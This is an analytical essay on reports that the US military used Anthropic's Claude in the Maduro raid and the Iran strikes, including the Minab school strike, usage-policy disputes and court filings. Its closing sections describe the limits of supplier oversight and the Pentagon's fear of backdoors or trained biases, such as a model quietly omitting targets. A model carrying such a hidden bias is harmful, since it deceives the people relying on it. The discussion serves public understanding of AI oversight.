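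Some later accounts claimed more than the original reports. Small Wars Journal's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Maduro Venezuela Raid* (2026) said the Wall Street Journal had reported "AI-enabled targeting" that helped with the bombing. The Journal had reported that the mission included bombing and that the military used Claude, but not that Claude helped choose what to bomb. Claude could have done so, since Palantir's Maven Smart System supports targeting, but neither the Journal's sources nor Axios's said that it did.

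Albergotti went to the other extreme, writing in the opinion part of his article that Claude "played no meaningful role" because the technology was not yet good enough. People at Palantir had told him that language models usually make up 10% to 20% of one of the company's custom applications, often to make the software easier to use. That general figure, from a company whose customers were worried about depending on Anthropic, is weak evidence about Claude's role in the raid. A small part of a program can still do something important, such as finding the one relevant message among thousands.

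The closest thing to official confirmation is a remark Emil Michael made on a podcast in March, which Ma reported, about Claude failing in "the next fight like this one". He had just discussed the Venezuela raid, and the remark makes little sense unless the military had relied on Claude there. It also fits poorly with Albergotti's view that Claude hardly mattered. But by March Michael was defending the decision to expel Anthropic, so he had a reason to stress how dangerous the dependence had been.

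The military very probably used Claude in the raid. Several anonymous sources said so, Michael implied it, and no other frontier model was available on the classified networks. Some of the Journal's sources may also have spoken to Axios, so there could be few independent witnesses. The many outlets that repeated the story added little evidence.

### The conversation between Anthropic and Palantir

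The raid became a turning point in the dispute because of a conversation that reportedly took place soon afterwards. Albergotti's account, which draws on a senior Defense Department official, is the fullest:

1. Palantir held one of its regular check-ins with Anthropic.
2. An Anthropic official discussed the raid with a senior Palantir executive.
3. The executive gathered that Anthropic disapproved of the use of its technology for that purpose, and worried that the company might resist such uses.
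4. The executive reported the conversation to the Pentagon.

Other accounts differ on what the person from Anthropic said. A senior administration official told Axios that Anthropic had asked *whether* the military used its software, in a way that implied it "might not approve if it was". Michael also said the question was whether Claude had been used. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* reports that the question was *how* the military had used it.

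A supplier could ask either question for ordinary technical reasons. The Palantir executive inferred that Anthropic disapproved, and the account passed through the Pentagon before it reached reporters. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, went further than the official Axios quoted, stating that Anthropic contacted Palantir "to raise concerns" about Claude's part in planning and carrying out the raid.

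Anthropic told Axios that it had not talked to the Pentagon about Claude's use in specific operations. It said it had not discussed this with Palantir or other partners either, "outside of routine discussions on strictly technical matters". An Anthropic spokesman told Semafor that the account of the exchange was "false" and that the company had not "expressed concerns" to its partners.

The denial has a large exception for routine technical discussions. Suppose an Anthropic manager asked at the check-in whether Claude was running during the Caracas operation and whether it coped with the load. The company could call that a routine technical discussion, while a nervous Palantir executive might take it as the start of an objection. According to Ma, Anthropic later described the inquiry as routine. So the two sides may agree that someone asked about the raid and disagree only about whether the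 question was a complaint.

The Palantir executive's impression is hard to test without a recording or notes, but it alarmed the Pentagon. The administration official told Axios that the department would reconsider its partnership with any company that might "jeopardize the operational success of our warfighters". By 17 February, a defence official had told Albergotti that Anthropic's models might be a "supply chain risk", ten days before Hegseth announced the designation.

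### The episode in the court record

Michael used the conversation as one of his grounds for that designation. In his memorandum of 2 March, he wrote that Anthropic's "hostile posture" had worsened when its leaders questioned a use of Claude "during a time of active military operations". He described the use as "clearly permitted" under Anthropic's contract with the prime contractor. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working.

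In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned whether the use was proper, in a comment to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational support software. That description fits Palantir. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's record did not show whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the job, had a moral or legal objection, or meant something else. Michael also did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

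The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of its tools. He did so before the orders of 27 February. Anthropic had earlier told Axios that it had not discussed specific operations with the Pentagon. Both accounts can be true if Amodei gave his assurance after the statement to Axios, in the second half of February.

The California court called the episode only the "Operation Incident", but it was almost certainly the exchange about Venezuela. Michael connected the two on the podcast, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic gave the federal appeals court in Washington press coverage linking the company's alleged concerns to the capture of Maduro. The episode cannot have been about the Iran strikes, because Amodei gave his assurance before they began.

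Albergotti places the conversation after the raid, but Michael placed it during active operations. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit likewise referred to an "ongoing overseas military operation". Special forces captured Maduro within minutes, so a conversation at a later check-in could not have interrupted his capture. Michael may have been referring to wider military activity around Venezuela, or he may have made the question sound more disruptive than it was.

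The appeals court also described a more serious disagreement than the California court had, over whether Anthropic's contractual prohibitions barred the use. The California court found only that an employee had questioned the use and taken no further action. If the appeals court is right, someone at Anthropic may have thought the operation broke the company's terms, though Anthropic suggested to that court that the episode was a misunderstanding. Even if the employee did suspect a breach, Amodei's assurance shows that the company's leadership did not adopt that view.

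Michael and Amodei's agreement that the contract was not broken is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents would normally be, because neither side had much to gain from alleging a breach. The Pentagon would have been accusing itself or its contractor of misusing Claude, and Anthropic was trying to save its government business. Amodei also had to rely on what others told him about the use, since Anthropic could not see the military's prompts. Still, both men knew more about the episode than the public does, and Michael had good reason to check the contract before calling the use "clearly permitted" in a formal document.

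### Whether the raid broke Anthropic's rules

The press coverage suggested that it did, mostly by placing two facts side by side. The Journal mentioned the bombing of Caracas and, in the next sentence, Anthropic's rules against facilitating violence, developing weapons and conducting surveillance. Fox News and the Guardian cited the same rules. Straight Arrow News' *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review* added the ban on "battlefield management applications". None of this quite amounts to an accusation, but the implied argument is:

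1. Anthropic's public Usage Policy forbids using Claude to facilitate violence.
2. That policy governed the military's use of Claude.
3. The military used Claude in the raid.
4. What Claude did there was a kind of use that the policy forbids.

If all four premises are true, the raid broke Anthropic's rules.

Anthropic's public usage policy bars using Claude to facilitate violence and makes no exception for soldiers. If Claude helped track Maduro, that would also be a problem under the policy's surveillance rule, because he had not consented.

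The public policy did not govern this use, so the argument fails. The Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to the looser government terms instead. Palantir's role is uncertain, but even if officials reached Claude by some other route, such as Amazon's classified cloud, they were still national security users, for whom Anthropic had written separate terms.

Anthropic appears to have had a separate usage policy for the military. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios that the military's existing policy contained "additional restrictions" beyond the two that Anthropic was fighting to keep, which suggests a separate document. The best evidence against this is a statement by Anthropic's spokesman, who told the Journal that any use of Claude, "whether in the private sector or across government", had to comply with "our Usage Policies". Taken alone, this sounds as if one set of rules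 covered everybody, but the plural could refer to several policies, and Anthropic was already using the name for its government terms too.

**The evidence supports the claim that the military used Claude in the raid**, though it comes mainly from anonymous sources and Michael's indirect remark. It doesn't establish what the military used Claude for.

Nobody outside the government and its contractors can check whether Claude was used in a forbidden way, because its task is secret. The answer also depends on which rules apply. Almost any useful help with the raid, including a summary of guard movements, could count as facilitating violence under Anthropic's public usage policy. The same summary would probably be permitted under the government terms as foreign intelligence analysis.

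A critic would struggle to repair the argument by citing the government terms instead of the public policy, because it is hard to find a term that the raid might have broken. Neither red line applies, since the target was a foreign leader in his own capital and no report suggests that Claude attacked anything by itself. American troops carried out the capture while officials followed it on their screens.

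If Claude's use in the raid broke any rule, it was more plausibly one of the unpublished restrictions. If the terms banned "lethal" or "kinetic" applications, as Fortune reported, using Claude to pick bombing targets in Caracas might have broken them, while using it to translate intercepted calls probably would not have. By Ellis's account, much of the operation was intelligence and cyber work, which the terms allowed. But he was talking about the CIA, and the February reports did not connect Claude to the agency's part in the raid.

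A source told Fox News that Anthropic could see both classified and unclassified use of Claude and was confident that all of it complied with the company's terms. The California court later found that Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so this confidence probably rested on its partners' assurances. The source's account adds little to what Michael and Amodei said.

Albergotti writes that many Democrats condemned the raid as lawless. Even an unlawful raid would not necessarily have broken Anthropic's terms, because their only known requirement of lawfulness concerns how agencies collect intelligence. Someone who thinks the raid was illegal could reasonably conclude that the terms were too permissive.

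The public evidence therefore does not show a breach. The argument made in the press fails because it applies the wrong rules. A corrected argument would need the full text of the government terms and an account of what Claude did, and neither is public.

### Whether Anthropic misled the public

A critic can accept all of this and still object to Anthropic's conduct. If a company advertises rules against violence but its unpublished terms allow it to support a raid that killed dozens, it gives people a false impression. On this view, showing that the military had separate terms makes Anthropic look worse, because the published rule was never going to apply.

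A charity might choose Claude partly because of the ban on violence. In February, its director might read about the raid, see Anthropic's statement that all government use must follow its Usage Policies, and find the ban in the public policy. She would probably conclude either that the military broke the rule or that Claude did nothing to help with the violence. Neither conclusion follows, because the public rule was not the one that applied. Experienced journalists judged the raid by the same public rule, so it would be unfair to call her careless.

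Anthropic did not hide its military work. It had announced its partnership with Palantir and the Claude Gov models, and its public policy mentions that some governments may get different terms. In February, Amodei wrote publicly about Claude's use in operational planning.

The exceptions Anthropic announced in June 2024 kept the ban on malicious cyber operations, but by January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations. The clearest public account of that change comes from the lawsuit. Someone who had found the 2024 announcement would have known that exceptions existed, but could have been more misled about how far they went than someone who had read only the public policy.

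Secrecy is only a partial excuse. Anthropic could not reveal what Claude did in a classified operation, and its contracts may have limited what it could say about the contracts themselves. But the categories of permitted use are not obviously secret, since the court listed three of them in a public ruling. OpenAI published the main clauses of its own Pentagon agreement within days of signing it.

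The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights saw the feud as a test of whether responsible deployment of AI is "genuinely possible—or merely aspirational". Part of that test is whether outsiders can find out what a company's commitments are, and on this point the criticism of Anthropic is largely right. Its February statement may have been accurate, given its broad use of the term "Usage Policies", but it encouraged readers to apply rules that did not govern the raid. Anthropic could have prevented most of the confusion, without disclosing anything about Caracas, by adding a sentence saying that military customers had separate, looser terms.

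## Claude in the Iran strikes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, a day after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) was the first to report that Claude was involved. People familiar with the matter told the paper that military commands around the world used Claude, including Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East. They said Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios. Central Command would not comment on the systems it was using against Iran.

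The Journal's sources were describing what Central Command used Claude for in general. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) tied all three tasks to the strikes. Olson may well be right, but the command could also have run its simulations weeks earlier, while planning the war, and used Claude mostly to read reports once the bombing began.

CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* reports that two sources confirmed the military had used Claude in the opening weekend's attack and was still using it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, told the network about more routine uses in the department, such as synthesising documents and making supply chains more efficient, but he was not talking about Iran in particular. Later in March, a source with direct knowledge of Claude's military capabilities said its main task was sifting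 through large numbers of intelligence reports, summarising them, picking out patterns and finding relevant information faster than an analyst could. The source said people still ran the targeting process.

That later story, CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war*, reports that the government terms allow the Pentagon to analyse foreign intelligence with Claude and require humans to make any decisions on military targets. This requirement seems to go further than the ban on fully autonomous weapons. If pilots bombed every target on a list that Claude drew up and nobody reviewed, people would still be firing the weapons, but no person would have chosen the targets. The requirement also counts against Fortune's report that Anthropic had banned all "lethal" uses, since there would be little reason to specify who decides on targets if Claude could not be used for targeting at all. CBS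 did not quote the clause, so its exact scope is uncertain.

Officials have confirmed the use of AI in the war but given few details. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in a video on 11 March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through data, DefenseScoop reported. He said they could reduce hours or days of work to seconds, and that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* reported that at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April he described meeting teams that used AI every day, and repeated that humans were "always in the loop". He named no product in either remark.

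The evidence that the military used Claude is better for Iran than for Venezuela. More sources have spoken to more news organisations, and they broadly agree that Claude helped people process intelligence. They agree much less about how close Claude came to choosing targets.

### What Maven did, and what Claude did within it

Most of the striking claims about AI in this war are about the Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that contains Claude along with many other models. *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post story carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that as the military planned the campaign, Maven suggested targets, gave their precise coordinates and ranked them by importance. Two people familiar with the system told the Post that pairing Maven with Claude had turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations.

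Other accounts don't distinguish between the two. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude itself suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, more carefully attributes the work to the "combined system". Commanders can ask it for a list of targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance, and it can produce a new list within minutes of reading damage reports. This description doesn't show which part of the system does what.

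Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude is an add-on to Maven. Maven could fuse data and assess bomb damage before large language models existed, and Palantir's AI Platform offered other models before Claude joined the classified networks. Citing Shashank Joshi of The Economist, the article says that Claude does not recommend targets directly, but helps coordinate Maven's other models and provides an interface that simplifies the operator's job.

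The first of these points shows that Maven can work without Claude, but it doesn't show what Claude did in March 2026. The second is harder to reconcile with the Journal's report of "target identification", though both could be true. Suppose Claude reads 400 intelligence reports and points out that three of them mention a missile unit moving into the same garage. An analyst checks the reports and enters the garage in Maven, which ranks it against other targets. Claude has helped identify a target, but the recommendation on the commander's screen comes from another part of the system.

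| Task | Reported for Maven as a whole | Reported for Claude specifically |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise intelligence reports | Yes | Yes, as its main task, according to CBS News |
| Simulate battle scenarios | Unclear | Yes, according to The Wall Street Journal |
| Identify possible targets | Yes | Yes in the Journal; Defense One disputes that it recommends them |
| Rank targets | Yes | Only as part of the combined system |
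| Match weapons to targets | Yes | Only as part of the combined system |
| Assess damage after a strike | Yes | Only as part of the combined system |

### The order allowed a phase-out

Trump's order of 27 February gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Anthropic's products. Hegseth told the company to keep serving the department in the meantime, so the military was allowed to use Claude on 28 February and for the rest of the spring. Several outlets nevertheless presented the use of Claude in Iran as defiance of the president. Ticong put "Despite Federal Ban" in a headline, and CBS News wrote that the military was using the tool despite a government-wide ban. Both articles mention the phase-out further down.

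The timing is still awkward for the Pentagon. Anthropic's complaint quoted the Journal's line about an attack launched with "the very same tools" within hours of the government's action. That is a fairer use of the timing, which bears on whether officials really thought Claude was dangerous but doesn't show that anyone disobeyed an order.

### Review time at a thousand targets a day

US forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). That is an average of one target every 86 seconds. The White House later counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 342 a day.

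The time a person could spend on each target depends on how many people were checking targets. The number of reviewers is unknown, so the table shows three possibilities. In all three, the teams work around the clock and each target needs only one team.

| Review teams working in parallel | Time per target, first 24 hours | Time per target, 38-day average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes |
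| 20 | 29 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes | 7 hours |

With 20 teams, reviewers would have time to compare old and new satellite photographs and search the internet for the address, but they might not have time to track down a colleague's note in another agency's files. The table slightly overstates the time available for each target, because it counts only the targets that US forces struck, and reviewers also spend time on targets they reject.

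But much of the checking for the first day's strikes probably took place long before it. A former senior defence official told the Post that the United States had been developing targets for a possible war with Iran for decades. The Israeli military said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites. A commander who strikes a missile base that analysts have studied since 2010 does not have to assess it from scratch in 29 minutes. However, planners also added hundreds of locations in the last few weeks before the strikes, which left less time to study them.

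After the first day, the pace fell to roughly 400 targets a day through 11 March, while the share of newly found targets presumably rose. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral now at a think tank, told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day and striking most of them, with perhaps less than four hours before the next strike. If he is right, the hardest decisions may have come after the first 24 hours, because by then analysts were finding and checking targets on the same day.

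Defense One, again drawing on Joshi, sets out how the process normally runs:

1. A commander asks for targeting options for a particular scenario.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, along with "no-strike" lists of places such as schools.
3. A "weaponeer" matches each target with a suitable munition.
4. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of the strikes.
5. Planning staff turn the database into a war plan.
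6. Operations staff use the plan to write orders for the units that will attack.

Software can shorten several of these steps without removing anyone from them. For instance, it can match munitions to targets in seconds. The lawyer's job is harder to shorten, because the difficult part is judging whether a target's description is true and how many civilians may be nearby.

Final approval usually rests with a three-star commander, or with someone more senior for sensitive targets, according to the Post's account in The Philadelphia Inquirer. A single commander approving all 1,000 targets on the first day would have had 86 seconds for each, even if he worked all 24 hours. More likely, commanders approved many of them in advance or in batches and relied on their staff's checks. Either would count as a human decision, but its quality would depend almost entirely on the information in each target's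 file.

Craig Jones, a Newcastle University lecturer who studies military lawyers, thinks it would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out the strikes at this speed and volume without AI. He told Fortune that adding AI multiplies the degree of error "by orders of magnitude" (Angelo, 2026, *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*). This was his own argument, and he gave no figures for it. A more modest version is hard to deny, because a military that uses AI to strike ten times as many targets at the same error rate will hit ten times as many wrong ones.

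### Accepting what the machine suggests

Time to check a suggestion is only useful if people check it. Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily "automation bias." It can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In targeting, they might approve a building because the software ranked it highly, or fail to look for a playground because no warning appeared.

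Klare reports that Nilza Amaral, a researcher at the London think tank Chatham House, fears that approving targets could become "a mere formality". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's founding director, warned in June that integrating Claude into Maven could dilute the role of human judgement. He asked of a thousand targets, "are they the right targets?" His warning carries some weight because he spent years arguing that the military should use more AI.

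Amaral and Shanahan offer expert judgements about a risk, and neither measured how officers behaved during the Iran campaign. It would be useful to know what share of proposed targets reviewers rejected, and how that share changed as the pace rose. A rate close to zero would suggest either very good proposals or very weak review, and investigators could tell which by including deliberately faulty proposals in a test. Central Command does not seem to have published any such figures or test results.

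Language models may make the problem worse because when Claude condenses 400 reports into a page, an officer reading the page can't see what was left out. A full check would mean reading the reports, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A sensible compromise is to check a sample and follow the summary's references for anything that would justify a strike, though it isn't publicly known whether Central Command required this.

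Officers can rely too heavily on files prepared by people as well as on machines, particularly when the files come from an official database. The worst known mistake of the campaign seems to have involved this kind of over-reliance.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force, in the southern city of Minab. Girls and boys studied there in separate rooms, though most reports call it a girls' school. Saturday 28 February was a school day. After staff heard that Tehran was being bombed, they began phoning parents, asking them to collect their children. Some families were on their way or waiting outside when the missiles hit.

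The Associated Press reconstructed the strike from satellite images, videos and interviews, in an account The Philadelphia Inquirer published as *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Several munitions hit the compound, at least five buildings were struck, and the school collapsed. It is unclear how many munitions hit the school. One father had picked up his 10-year-old son but left two young relatives behind because they said their own father was coming. The boy's father heard the explosions about ten minutes later.

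The time of the attack is also uncertain. The provincial governor put it at about 10:45 a.m., but another father, Abdollah Karyanipak, told the Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was standing outside when the first missile struck. He lost two sons, aged 7 and 8. A government-linked media organisation was present when he spoke, which is a reason for some caution about the details, but not for doubting that the attack happened.

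Published death tolls differ:

| Who counted | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Airwars, a group in London that tracks conflicts | 157 to 168 | At least 123 |
| Amnesty International | More than 150 | At least 120 |
| Iranian state media, as the AP reported | 168 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media, as the Washington Post reported | At least 175 | "Many" |
| Iranian state media, as KEYT reported in July | 182 | 168 |

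Airwars has the most reliable figures, because it spent months matching the dead to names. It identified 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, 26 members of staff and five parents who had each lost at least one child. It also estimates that 95 to 111 people were injured. Part of the disagreement may come from the number 168, which some reports give as the total and others as the number of children. Iran's government has used that number heavily in its propaganda, including on the football team's World Cup badges, which has not helped independent checking.

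The United States very probably carried out the strike. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the Post identified a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a building near the school. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has any. The New York Times (2026) verified the video and reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry pointed to American responsibility. Trump had suggested, without evidence, that Iran might have done it, and in late June he still said, "I don't think it was us."

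### How a school stayed on the target list

The reported cause is an old and rather mundane failure of record-keeping. Satellite images in the Post's story and a Los Angeles Times investigation, which The Decoder summarised, suggest the following sequence:

1. The building originally belonged to the naval base. By early 2016 a wall separated the two, and the school had its own entrances. A play area appears on Google Earth from 2017.
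2. In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. Nobody had linked that tool to the official target database, so the note never reached the commanders.
3. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry in the database.
4. The military struck it on the first day of the war, apparently believing that it was still a military site.

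Accounts differ on what the planners thought they were hitting. One person told the Post that the building was an approved target listed as a factory. Another knew of an arms depot in the same area but could not say whether the military had confused the two. An American official told the AP that the people who developed targets did not know the building was a school.

The official database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on staff entering information by hand. An automated replacement is years late. Each entry has an office responsible for keeping it current. In this case, that was probably either the Defense Intelligence Agency or Central Command's intelligence staff. A person familiar with the process said the number of targets may have overwhelmed them.

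Reviewers would normally have had a last chance to catch the mistake when they rechecked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). An officer can also order "target vetting", an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence, but it is unclear whether anyone did so for the school. Three people familiar with the process told the Post that older targets may not have received fresh vetting because the campaign was so large and moved so quickly.

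Policy choices may have contributed too. Hegseth had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists, which people in the Pentagon already knew were out of date. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all the feasible precautions that the laws of war require.

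By mid-July the Pentagon had still not published its findings on the school strike. It had opened a formal investigation in March, which Michigan Public (2026) reported would include interviews with everyone from the planners to those who carried out the strike. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, and on 19 May Central Command's chief said the inquiry was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). In a story carried by KEYT, an official said the failures went back years and needed further examination. On 13 July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). By comparison, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone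 strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

### Whether Claude had a part in it

People suspected almost immediately that AI had played a role, and more than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask about it. The public evidence is inconclusive, and CBS News could not verify whether the military had used Claude in this strike.

Claude cannot have caused the original error, because Anthropic did not release it until 2023. The building had become a school by early 2016, and the analyst's note went astray in 2019. Officials told the Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake. A former senior defence official warned the Post against assuming that Maven was involved, saying he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list.

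Albergotti goes further and concludes that humans are to blame and AI is not. He argues that an AI system would probably not have made this mistake, because it could have compared satellite images or searched the internet. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But his argument is about what a well-designed system might have done. Maven was in use and nobody caught the error, so either the military had not set it up to look for such errors or somebody ignored the result.

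New targeting software can also pass on old human errors. Maven took in the military's data and ranked targets by importance. If the school's entry still described a naval facility, Maven could have given it a high priority and precise coordinates, and Claude could have repeated the description in a summary of the file. The software would then have made a false record look more current and better supported than it was. Klare reports something similar, writing that the school ended up on "an AI-generated target list" without enough human supervision. He attributes this to Central Command's preliminary assessment, but he also writes that it is unclear whether AI played a role, so the phrase is weak evidence that it did.

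A third possibility is that AI mattered only by speeding up the campaign. Defense One takes the strike as a sign that Maven lets the military find targets faster than people can validate them. That is plausible given the doubts about re-vetting. But analysts had reviewed the building several times in the years before the war, without time pressure, and did not change its entry. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check new images or the right database.

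Lawfare argues that the real problem was the Pentagon's flawed process for choosing targets, and that whether AI was part of it matters less. This seems right for preventing another such strike, because linking the databases and updating the no-strike lists would help with or without Claude. The argument is less satisfying for judging Anthropic, because the company's responsibility depends partly on what Claude did.

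### Amodei's answer in June

In a June Bloomberg interview, reported in The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026), Amodei called the school strike "a really terrible thing to happen". He said Anthropic had no access and did not "know exactly how these models were used". But he said the use case did not violate the company's policies, because Anthropic had established the principle that "a human makes the final decision", and he thought that principle "was obeyed here".

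His answer fits the wording of the limit. Anthropic forbids weapons that select and attack targets with no human decision, and the terms that CBS described require people to decide on targets. Neither rule requires the decision to be correct. If an officer approved the school as a target after reading a false description of it, the strike met Anthropic's condition regardless of how many children died.

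The Next Web objects that Amodei can't know this if he doesn't know how the military used Claude. That is a little too strong, because he had some grounds for his belief even without knowing those details. American procedure requires people to approve targets, Cooper had said publicly that humans made the final decisions, and one of the Post's sources described the building as an approved target. No report suggests that software launched the missile by itself.

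Still, all of that describes the military's usual practice, and it comes mostly from the military itself. Amodei had no independent way to confirm that the military followed it in this case, so he could justifiably say little more than "I think". His broader claim, that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, needs more support. The government terms appear to contain other restrictions, and he could hardly rule out a breach of those without knowing what Claude had done, if anything.

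Anthropic's published limit sets no minimum standard for human review, so an officer who spent five seconds on the school's file would have satisfied it. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, warned that targeting could become so fast that human approval is little more than a "rubber stamp".

Amodei's case against fully autonomous weapons depends on people catching a model's mistakes. In Minab, the person who approved the strike appears to have relied on a record that had been wrong for about ten years. A reviewer using the same faulty record as the software would be unlikely to catch the mistake. The rule would protect people only if it required a check against separate, recent evidence, such as a new satellite image, before a person approved a target Claude had helped find.

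## What Anthropic could see and stop

Amodei said in June that he did not know how the military had used Claude in Iran, which is normal with Claude Gov. Once a copy of Claude Gov is running on a classified network, Anthropic can't see what people ask it and can't switch it off.

The supplier of an AI model can enforce a limit in three ways:

- **A contract term.** The customer promises not to use the model for a certain purpose. If the customer breaks the promise, the supplier can complain, sue or end the contract, but only if it finds out.
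- **Monitoring.** Separate software checks requests as they come in. It may record them, alert someone or block them.
- **Trained refusals.** The supplier trains the model to decline certain requests. This works even where the supplier can't see anything, because the model carries the training with it.

Suppose a contract forbids using a model to find a private person's home address, and a user asks for one anyway. If the contract is the only protection, the model gives the address. A monitor that can block requests would stop this one, and a model with the right training would decline it.

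### Which of these Claude Gov had

Commercial Claude has all three, according to the August 2026 ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Claude Gov has looser or weaker versions of them.

| Type of limit | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Contract term | The public Usage Policy | The government terms |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
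| Trained refusals | Yes | Fewer; whether they cover the two red lines is not public |

Anthropic cannot read Claude Gov's risk scores. The court did not say who can, though presumably the Pentagon or the contractor running the system can. The scores might help an investigator find suspicious requests later, but they can't stop a request or alert Anthropic to it.

Training Claude to refuse would only partly enforce the two red lines, because a single request often doesn't show that answering it would help cross them. If an agency split a whole city's messages into 5,000 batches and asked Claude to summarise each one, every batch might look like ordinary intelligence work. A request to choose between two vehicles looks the same whether an officer will review the answer or a drone will act on it immediately.

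The court called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technologically. That is accurate for a model already in use, but Anthropic can shape a model through training before delivering it. Anthropic acknowledged this in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April in the federal appeals court in Washington. Its ability to shape the model before delivery became the more serious part of the Pentagon's case against the company.

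### What happens to a model after delivery

The district court described how a new version of Claude reaches the military:

1. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or a prime contractor.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, but it responds to feedback.
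3. The Pentagon approves the model and puts it into use. From then on the model is static, meaning that it does not change by itself and Anthropic cannot alter it.
4. If Anthropic wants to change something, it has to train a new model. The new model goes through the same tests and replaces the old one completely.

Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. He had an interest in showing that the company was harmless. But the government offered no evidence against his account, and its lawyers relied on his description of the testing.

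Some Anthropic engineers with security clearances may have seen more. Emil Michael said in a court declaration that they might have access to deployed models. Anthropic replied that only the Pentagon could grant such access, and that the engineers would work for the Pentagon under its supervision. An engineer might therefore learn how one team used Claude, but the company would still not know how the Pentagon used it overall.

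Anthropic would have had few options even if it had learned of a breach. It could have protested, gone to court or refused to supply the next version. Ending its contract with Palantir would not have switched Claude off, because the copy on the network would have kept working until someone with access removed it.

### The February claim that Anthropic could see classified use

In February, an unnamed source told Fox News that Anthropic had "visibility" into classified use and was confident of the military's compliance. Two months later, Anthropic told the appeals court that after deployment it had "no access to the model, no visibility into how it is used".

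The anonymous source's statement and the court filing can both be true only if the source meant "visibility" loosely. The filing is much more credible. The Pentagon had every reason to dispute the evidence it cites but did not rebut it, while the source spoke anonymously when Anthropic needed to reassure the public about the Venezuela raid.

Anthropic may still have had some basis for its confidence. The source also mentioned the partners' own compliance policies, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Fox News, "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance." Palantir supplied the application many staff used to reach Claude, so it could presumably see more than Anthropic. Anthropic also received feedback from government customers and would have known something about the tools Palantir had built around its model.

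If Palantir told Anthropic that it had built Claude into a tool for summarising intelligence reports, and that its compliance staff had found no problems, Anthropic could reasonably conclude that most use was probably acceptable. But it could not rule out breaches, since an analyst might have pasted purchased data about Americans into the same tool. A contractor also has little incentive to look hard for breaches by an important customer.

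### The fear that Anthropic would disable or bias Claude

The Pentagon worried that Anthropic had too much control. In his memo of 2 March, Michael wrote that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed a red line. He also warned of "hidden biases or backdoors". A backdoor is a concealed way into a system.

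Anthropic would need access to the running model to disable Claude during a raid, but it could bias Claude through training without that access, for example by making a future version quietly leave certain kinds of targets off its lists.

On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

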